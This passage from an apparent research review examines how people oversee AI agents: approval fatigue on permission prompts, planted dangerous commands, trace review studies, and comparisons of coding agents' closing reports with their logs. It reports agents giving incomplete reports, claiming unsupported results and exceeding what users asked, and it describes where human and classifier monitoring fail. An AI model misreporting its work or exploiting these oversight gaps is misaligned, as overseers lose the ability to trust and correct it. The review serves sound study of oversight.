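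### How often investors open the reports

The SEC's access logs measure attention more directly. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) studied requests to the SEC's public filing database from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its release. The average annual report in *Lazy Prices* had about 44,500 words, which takes just over three hours to read. According to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, annual reports were more than six times as long in 2014 as in 1995.

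A request for a report doesn't show that the person read it, since someone may download it for a single table. Others read the report without appearing in the logs, which, as Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, miss people who get their information from company websites, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg.

Baeza (2022), in *Investor Attention, Textual Style, and Insider Trading Plans*, found that investors open more of a company's earlier filings when its new annual report is hard to read or negative in tone. Reading filings also seems to affect prices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements*, found that earnings surprised investors less when more people had downloaded filings beforehand.

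Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern for changes in wording from one year's report to the next. The changes predicted returns about a fifth less strongly when an unusually large share of investors downloaded both reports, although the result was clearly significant for only two of the four similarity measures. Investors choose which reports to open, so none of these studies proves that reading caused the difference.

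The cost of reading does not fully explain why investors missed the changes. The *Lazy Prices* sample contains about 4,300 annual reports per year, which about seven people working full time could read once. A large fund could afford to hire them, but it would not have known in advance that looking for changes in wording was worth the expense.

Paid overseers and professional investors both have a reason to read, but their incentives differ. Investors can choose which companies to follow and profit most from noticing what others have missed, while overseers have to review whatever the agent did and usually earn nothing extra for finding a fault. Neither the shopping records nor the access logs can show how much an overseer would read.

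### Writing for programs

Programs can now make the comparisons that many investors skipped. Research Affiliates' *NLP for Long Horizon Factor Investing* calculates Jaccard similarity scores for filings going back to the mid-1990s. These scores can identify a heavily rewritten report, but adding one sentence to a 44,500-word report would barely change its score.

Companies may also adapt their writing to the programs that read it. Allee, DeAngelis and Moon (2018), in *Disclosure “Scriptability”*, measured how easily programs can process a filing and found some evidence that markets respond faster to filings that are easier to process. Faster responses give companies a reason to make good news easy for a program to find and to phrase bad news in words the program would not count as negative. The result does not show that companies do this. If they did, a person reading the same report might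 notice nothing unusual. Prompt injection is a malicious version of the same practice.

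## Experiments with shorter and clearer disclosures

Browsing records show how rarely people open a long standard text, but not what those people would learn from a shorter version or one that appeared on the screen without a click. To test this, researchers write the text themselves, randomly assign readers to different versions and question them afterwards. Most of these experiments use privacy policies and terms of service.

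### The NameDrop experiments

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop, supposedly to evaluate it before launch. Students could agree to its privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. All the students then had to view the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

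The terms contained two planted clauses. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. The other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Most students (93%) accepted the terms, and the researchers counted 98% as having missed the clauses.

In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over from a paid survey panel. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, which now allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera and microphone at any time. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney within six months, and 83.4% accepted them. The median time spent on the terms was 32 seconds, compared with 14 seconds among the students. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, 32 seconds is enough to read about 125 of the 4,741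 words.

To count missed clauses in the repeat, the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns about the two documents. Four people mentioned the organs, one mentioned the camera or microphone, and nobody mentioned the NSA. This method overlooks anyone who noticed the kidney clause but took it for a joke. Although 83 people rejected the terms, they had spent no longer on the page than the people who accepted, so it is doubtful that many of them had found the clause. The reading times are firmer evidence than the reported concerns. Participants also knew that they could delete the account after the evaluation, so they had less at stake than someone joining a real network.

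### Why people skip the text

In the student experiment, those who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms. But among the older adults, only 7.8% raised length as a concern and 3.2% raised complexity. Others were in a hurry to reach the site. One wrote, "I click join, excited to start exploring new site." In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, also called *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar (2016) argued that shorter and simpler policies would solve only part of the problem, because people see any notice as a burden on the way to what they came for.

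Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also blame the design of the page. They argue that a large "Join" button above small links to the policies teaches people that reading is unimportant. In an experiment by Steinfeld that they describe, almost 80% of the 64 people who saw only a link to a policy agreed to it without opening it. But those who saw the 451-word policy on the screen spent close to a minute on it, about half the time it takes to read. The NameDrop students had spent slightly less time on terms of service that were 4,316 words long, according to IBTimes UK. If people spend about a minute on a text regardless of its length, they should read a larger share of a shorter one.

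People do not reliably report how often they skip reading. Even leaving out unclear answers, only 57% of the older adults said they often or sometimes agree without reading, but 78% had just done so. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, they claimed to have spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up. An organisation that asks its staff whether they review their agents' work may get equally unreliable answers.

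### Simpler notices that changed little

The best-known negative result is in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, and the two worried that readers would distrust a result that supported it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they so circulated their paper among colleagues before collecting any data.

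In one experiment, a market research firm ran a survey that asked about risky sexual behaviour and supposedly supported the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. An alarming privacy notice told respondents that the researchers would sell their answers, pass them to insurance companies and take no particular care to protect them. Six versions of the notice had the same content but followed the usual advice on clear disclosure, such as using informative titles, concrete examples and active language, to different degrees. A control group saw a blank screen. The published study also covers a warning box that listed only the five terms people would least expect.

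Ben-Shahar and Chilton report that simplifying a privacy notice had "little or no effect" on how well respondents understood it, how much sensitive information they shared or what rights they thought they had. Chilton told colleagues that people were "very pleased with our policy", but those who had seen a blank screen were also satisfied. Ben-Shahar (2017) later told the US Congress that simplified privacy disclosures would not affect consumers' behaviour and advised it to look for other kinds of regulation.

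The effect on understanding is less clear-cut than the phrase "little or no effect" suggests. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a literature review for the UK government, reports scores from a sample of 1,484 people. Those who saw the warning box answered an average of 1.53 out of five questions correctly, while the average for the other versions was below one. The box therefore raised the number of correct answers by more than half, but its readers still got most of the questions wrong and shared as much sensitive information as everyone else.

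### Six trials in the UK

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, also ran six randomised trials in 2018 with 7,953 people, chosen to resemble the UK population. Participants visited a fictional company's website, then answered eight multiple-choice questions about its terms or privacy policy.

In the first trial, 1,812 people went through the checkout of a clothes shop with a T-shirt in their basket. The control group could click a link to read the terms. A second group saw the full terms in a scrolling box, and two other groups saw a summary of four key terms, either as captions to icons or as questions and answers. The question-and-answer summary increased the number of correct answers about the terms by 36.0%, the icon summary by 33.9% and the scrolling box by 26.3%. On questions about the terms that the summaries emphasised, people who saw a summary scored 80.7% higher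 than the control group. The summaries did not lead more people to open the full text.

The later trials were less encouraging.

| Text | What the control group saw | Effect of the new designs on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop's terms | A link | Up 26.3% to 36.0% |
| Shop's privacy policy | A link | Up 13.7% to 22.0% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points in a paragraph, and a link | Two designs up 6.8% and 8.9%; one with no significant change |
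| Social network's privacy policy | Full text, about 1,900 words | One design down 7.7%; two with no significant change |
| Phone contract | Full text, about 1,400 words | No significant change |
| Room-sharing site's terms | Full text, about 1,000 words | No significant change |

The phone contract trial most directly tested whether people absorb more of a shorter text. The researchers cut the contract from 1,440 words to 700 by removing repetition and unnecessary words. Scores rose by 0.04 of a question, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding icons to the social network's already long policy made people understand it less well. Using shorter words and sentences in the room-sharing terms made no overall difference to understanding. It seemed to help people with few or no qualifications, but this appeared only in an unplanned analysis, and similar differences disappeared when the researchers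 widened the group slightly.

The price comparison trial tested two ways of presenting information that agents' interfaces also use. Short explanations that popped up as people typed in their details raised scores by 8.9%. Hiding the key points under headings that people had to click reduced scores on those points by 8.2%, though this result was only weakly significant. A similar change to Claude Code moved its list of files behind a keyboard shortcut.

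### Why the results differ

Attention probably explains part of the difference between the Chicago experiment and the early UK trials. UK participants knew that questions were coming and earned about ten pence for each correct answer. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to answer a survey. The notice was one more screen to get through, and a clearer summary would not help anyone who didn't look at it. The size of this effect had not been measured, as the Behavioural Insights Team's review found no study that compared people paid for understanding terms with people who were not.

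Payment cannot fully explain the gains, because participants in the trials without gains earned the same rewards. It also didn't get most people to read. In the trial with the shop's privacy policy, only 16% of the control group opened the policy, a smaller share than in either NameDrop experiment. Adding a "5 min read" label raised this to about 33%. The researchers wondered whether "3 hour read" would have the opposite effect, which is also relevant to getting overseers to open an agent's log.

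What the control group saw explains more of the pattern. In the two trials with the largest gains, the control group had to click a link to see any of the terms, and most people did not. A new design could therefore help just by putting some text in front of them. In the T-shirt trial, the question-and-answer summary added 1.22 correct answers, and the scrolling box, which had no summary, added 0.88. The scrolling box thus produced nearly three quarters of the summary's improvement without shortening the text. Where the full text was already on the screen, none of the designs raised overall scores. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents also had a notice in front of them, except for the blank-screen group, so their experiment most resembles the UK trials that found no gain.

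The two sets of researchers also described similar effects differently. In the T-shirt trial, the best summary raised the share of questions that people answered correctly by 15 percentage points, from 42% to 57%, which the researchers reported as an increase of 36.0%. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's warning box raised the share by more than 10 points, from under 20% to 31%, but they called the effect little or none. The questions differed in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but the two results on understanding are closer than these descriptions suggest.

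### Whether better understanding changes what people do

The two sets of results hardly conflict on behaviour, partly because the studies measured different things. Ben-Shahar and Chilton recorded what people disclosed, while the UK researchers only asked participants how much they trusted the company and how likely they were to use it. In the T-shirt trial, neither answer changed, even among people who had learned more about the terms.

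One explanation is that people understood the notices and didn't mind. Bambauer (2017), in *Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?*, asked people online the most they would pay for various products, with or without a one-sentence notice. The median for a painkiller was $67.50 without a notice and $40 with a warning about heart attacks and strokes. A notice that a DNA testing company sold access to its customers' data made the answers more varied but did not shift the typical price. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 40 people, but they suggest that a single sentence can influence a decision when people care about its content.

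Others may have assumed that objecting was pointless. The University of Chicago Law School describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit extracts from Facebook's and Google's policies. The wording made no measurable difference, even though evidence suggested that participants had read the extracts closely. In both groups, many believed they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive.

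Summaries can change behaviour when readers care about the danger and can easily avoid it. In a laboratory experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team reviewed, 222 people installed fictional programs that came with advertising software. When they had access only to the long licence, 17% cancelled the installation, compared with 56% when a summary appeared first. An overseer who learns that an agent is about to delete a customer database is in much the same position as these users, and has a stronger reason to act than someone reading that a survey firm might sell their answers. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result on behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what overseers would do with a good summary, but their evidence that people barely absorb notices is more relevant.

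### What the summary leaves out

The UK researchers wrote both the summaries and the questions, so they knew which terms would matter. No one summarising an agent's work has that advantage. In the phone contract trial, the summary table contained the answers to five of the eight questions. It raised scores on those five by 7.3% but lowered scores on the other three by 6.9%, even though the full contract was on the same page.

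In the T-shirt trial, by contrast, people who saw a summary did at least as well as the control group on the terms it omitted, probably because few people in the control group had opened the terms and the summary had little reading to replace. In the phone contract trial, the control group had the whole text in front of them, and the table seems to have drawn attention away from the text. If the same is true of overseeing agents, a summary would clearly help an overseer who otherwise looks at nothing, but it could make omitted faults harder to catch for one who usually reads the log or the changed code.

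A summary can also make readers feel better informed than they are. In four of the trials, participants rated their own understanding before answering the questions. Their confidence had almost no relation to their scores on the price comparison site (a correlation of 0.02) and little on the social network (0.12). Cutting the text of the phone contract by half made people more confident but not better informed. The summary table raised confidence the most, and it also raised trust in the company. The researchers advise treating these secondary results with care because they made many comparisons. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a summary by how well informed its readers feel.

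*Plain English in User Terms* (Dagogo-Jack and Samples, 2025) examines how readable summaries of user terms affect consumers' trust. Companies could exploit this effect. UGA Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?* reports the team's concern about "privacy washing", in which marketers use friendly language and summaries to make people comfortable handing over their data.

### Summaries written by AI

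Recent experiments replace the human summariser with a model. In *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026), participants decided whether to accept the terms of several online services. They all had access to the same policies, and some also had an AI assistant that explained clauses and indicated risks. Those with the assistant understood significantly more about what data the services collected, how long they kept it and whom they shared it with. They also said the explanations helped them find relevant information without reading the whole policy. The questions covered standard topics that any competent summary would include, so the experiment is weak evidence about unusual terms like NameDrop's kidney clause.

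Other studies examine users' experience of reading. *TermSight* (2025) tested a tool that adds AI-written one-sentence summaries to terms of service and colours them according to their relevance and the power they give the company. Participants found the terms easier to read with the tool and were more willing to spend time on them. Willingness matters because many people skip such texts, but the UK trials give reason not to treat ease as a sign of understanding. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann built a browser extension for *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025). Users liked its summaries but worried that the model might invent content.

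*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) compared six ways of presenting a privacy policy, none of which used AI summaries. Each was followed by a quiz, and the study measured success by how many people answered at least five of six questions correctly. One of the two most successful designs showed people the full policy first and then an illustrated recap of its key terms. The recap supplemented the full text instead of replacing it. This approach is feasible for a short document but not for a long agent log.

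### From consumers to overseers

An overseer approving an agent's work is often more like a NameDrop student than a paid participant in the UK, because the summary appears when the overseer wants to get on with something else. An organisation could give overseers a reason to pay attention, for instance by occasionally asking a question about what the agent did before accepting an approval. The T-shirt trial suggests that attentive people can learn the main points from a few lines, and that showing those lines on the screen works much better than linking to them.

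Reading a summary closely does not reveal what it omits. The UK researchers selected terms from a document they had written, but an agent has to select from everything it has read and done, and it may not detect that an outdated instruction or a misleading web page influenced its work. Even an overseer who studied every closing message from Codex in Xu and Wu's runs would rarely have learned that the instruction file conflicted with the code.

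## Experiments on people supervising agents

In the consumer experiments, people read one document and made one decision. Someone supervising an agent may make dozens of decisions in an hour while doing other work, and nearly all of the agent's requests are harmless. Researchers have planted harmful requests among them to see how often people notice.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published a study testing whether people would approve a dangerous command. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a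 clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed.

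| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the two would have caught 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. Adding the classifier to a tester working alone would have raised the rate from 13.6% to 89.6%.

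The testers were an even weaker backup to the classifier than their overall rate suggests. They caught six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they and the classifier had made mistakes independently, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). Chance would rarely produce a shortfall this large, so some commands were apparently hard for both.

### Fatigue and competing work

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, calls this problem approval fatigue. People who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

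Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. The testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue doesn't explain those misses either. A better explanation is automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated system for their attention. The testers were in that position because they had coding work to finish and each prompt interrupted it.

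### Limits of the test setting

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command and may notice at once that it names the wrong folder. Testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do lasting harm. But detection should have been easier because they knew someone was evaluating them and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The study cannot show which of these effects was larger, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how often users catch dangerous commands in their own work.

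It is also unclear how expert the testers were. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but, according to Willison, developers in the caption of its chart. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it was defending a change to its own product.

The study probably understates how much users can help when the question is what they meant. In Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, and the person who made the request is well placed to know this. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto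 mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic's August article, people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. The earlier article put the figure at 93%. The rate alone doesn't establish how well people review the prompts, though both articles treat it as a sign that people approve by habit.

Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. One reviewer rejects all 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unnecessary. A second reviewer rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of the commands. Planting a command known to be dangerous, and checking whether each reviewer rejects it, would reveal the difference between them.

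The testers seem to have paid some attention, since they rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, whereas users reject 3% of prompts in general. The comparison is loose because the people and the settings differ.

Many commands run without anyone being asked to approve them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate covers only the remaining prompts. In a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% said they review an agent's changes step by step, and 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip review of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.

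Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan arrives before the work begins and describes it in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they want. But users may also reject a plan because they want a different design or have thought of something to add, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful to begin with. The rejection rate therefore shows that users respond to plans, but it doesn't show whether they catch dangerous ones.

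### When people expect danger

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were malicious or risky. The average player missed a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Players had volunteered for a game about spotting threats, so their better results are weak evidence of how people perform in normal work, where threats are rare.

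The results also show why studies should report false-alarm rates alongside catch rates. Just over 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing build output 45% of the time. Anthropic's article does not report how often its testers rejected safe commands.

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The game displayed that script just above the prompt, including a section that sent data to an outside address. Players who approved the command either did not read that section or did not connect it with their decision. Players missed "npm run analyze" and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

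### Reviewing an agent's trace

Permission prompts require a person to make decisions while the agent is working. A person can instead let the agent finish and then check its answer against the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

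In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Of the six participants this affected, three noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Reading the trace did not always help. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant believed a trace that listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

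The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the written account and 15 with the specification. Each format was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable and still include an error such as a wrong price. The flowchart displayed the process more prominently than anything else.

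For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
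|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | not reported |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

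Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of individual results. Participants who correctly detected a wrong answer took 41.2 seconds less on average with the new interface, and their times typically varied by about 61.7 seconds. Dividing 41.2 by 61.7 gives about 0.67, and a small correction for sample size reduces this to 0.65. The reported value is negative because the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

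A large g can still be very uncertain. The interval for the 41-second saving includes zero, so the new interface may have saved no time. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if several judgements by the same person were independent. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and the result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface.

The new interface did not help people catch more errors. They detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, and made two more correct judgements with the new one because they rejected fewer right answers. But when they missed an error, they were more certain that the agent was right if they had used the new interface. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused this. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a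 tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

These participants had only one task, so divided attention cannot be the main reason they missed nearly half the errors. Many checked the arithmetic or compared the screenshots with the text when the error was elsewhere. They had about five minutes per answer and unrestricted use of a browser, and some redid the task, which leaves little benefit from delegating it. Redoing the task may also have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

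### Silent and obvious defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined where such checks fail. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and had an obvious defect in two. Participants had to run automatic checks and get a pass before moving on. Code with a silent defect passed, while code with an obvious defect failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

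Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The researchers also report that participants readily identified the obvious defects, but this is a weak comparison because nobody could continue until the checks passed.

Nearly everyone did more than run the required checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

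| What happened in tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

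In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. A participant had to think specifically about refunds to choose that test.

Once people had produced evidence that could expose the defect, they usually fixed it (in 26 of 35 cases). The main difficulty was choosing the right test. Skill seems to have mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Detection varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

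Participants who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, so an employer could not have identified them by how busy they looked. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who had found the defect.

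An obvious defect may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Complacency could explain the drop if one success was enough to restore people's trust. But the 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and participants overall did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the obvious one.

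Feedback was more clearly associated with improvement. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been correct, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. More of their checks revealed the defect, but they did not check more often and their confidence hardly changed. Practice and suspicion could each account for some of the gain. One participant said the results had made them think there might be "a trap in the questions".

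### Which forms of review worked better

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. None of the experiments in this section compares all four, and their tasks differ too much to rank the four by the share of problems people catch, but they do give some reasons to prefer certain kinds of review.

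Planning is the best-supported way to prevent problematic actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

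This fits the first Magentic-UI study, where participants often used the planning stage to add their own preferences. Users know things about their goals that an agent can't look up, and a plan gives them a chance to share them. But people approve a plan before the agent has done most of its reading. The aquarium's prices depended on whether the visitors lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed they did not. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A plan is equally unlikely to reveal a misleading web page the agent hasn't opened yet.

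People can catch problems like these by watching the agent work, but this requires continuous attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. But the interface showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other, so participants had to divide their attention, and several said their focus had narrowed.

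Reviewing the result worked best when the reviewer had a specific way to prove the agent wrong. The refund test provided one, whereas an explanation of the agent's steps mostly gave people reasons to agree with it. The people who devised good tests may have been better programmers, so giving everyone the same instructions might help less than the figures suggest. The evidence needed to prove an agent wrong is often available, though. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed agent runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

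Approving commands one at a time has the weakest support. The prompts interrupt other work, the commands are nearly always harmless, and a command may depend on a script or file that the prompt does not include. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement. Fewer prompts would probably reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. An organisation using this approach would therefore still need to plant faults among the remaining prompts to test whether its reviewers catch them.

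## Agents' summaries compared with what happened

Many overseers read the agent's final message and perhaps glance at the changed files, but don't approve each command or watch the agent work. The agent's program keeps a log, so researchers can check how much of the work that message covers.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' summaries with what happened in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code ran 83% of the sessions, and OpenCode, Codex, Gemini CLI and some smaller tools ran the rest.

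### How much of the log a report covers

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split each closing message into claims, such as "I edited the login file" or "all tests pass". Software matched a claim to a logged action if both named the same file or command, and a model handled the claims these rules could not match. Each claim could match at most one action. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched.

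Suppose an agent reads five files, edits two, deletes an old folder and runs the tests twice, for ten actions in all. Its closing message is "I fixed the bug in login.py, and all tests pass." One claim matches an edit and the other matches a test run, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If the message had mentioned the deletion instead of the tests, omission would still be 0.8, because a deletion counts the same as opening a file.

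Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, meaning that reports referred to about one action in eleven on average.

Much of this follows from how the score is calculated. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report with those numbers cannot score below 0.93, even if every claim is true and well chosen. A claim such as "I updated all the test files" counts as one match, though it may describe thirty edits.

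The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading files, writing files or running commands. The researchers scored each list with F1, which is twice the number of matching actions divided by the combined length of the list and the log. The mean score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match.

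Length also limits this score. A reader who correctly lists four of 59 actions scores 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13, and the median session scored 0.143. The researchers had also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. But a developer would assume that the agent read a file before editing it, and would probably identify more of the actions.

The rate of omissions from agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. An overseer therefore can't rely on a report's completeness to decide which sessions need a closer look.

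### When the agent departs from its plan

For 2,327 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could also compare the report with the agent's stated plan. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan and in the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports an edit and a test run, both reported steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log. The share of reported steps found in the plan minus the share found in the log is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive difference means that the report matches the plan more closely than the work.

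Overall, reports resembled the agent's plan about as much as they resembled the log of its actions, with a median difference of zero. But the difference grew as the agent's actions departed further from its plan (a rank correlation of 0.55), and where they departed most, reports typically resembled the plan more than the log. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this.

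Part of the relationship may come from the method, because both measures depend on the same log. If the software mislabels a test run, the agent appears to have skipped a planned step and the report appears to include a step that never happened. The comparison is also coarse, because there are so few claims per report, and it cannot show why reports lean toward the plan. Still, the finding should worry an overseer who approved a plan and later checks the report against it, because the two may match best when the agent did something else.

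### The check that failed

Omission and recoverability don't measure whether an agent's claims are true. The model that placed the difficult claims also judged whether the log supported them, and by its judgements 35.3% of claims lacked support. To test these judgements, the researchers coded 99 claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

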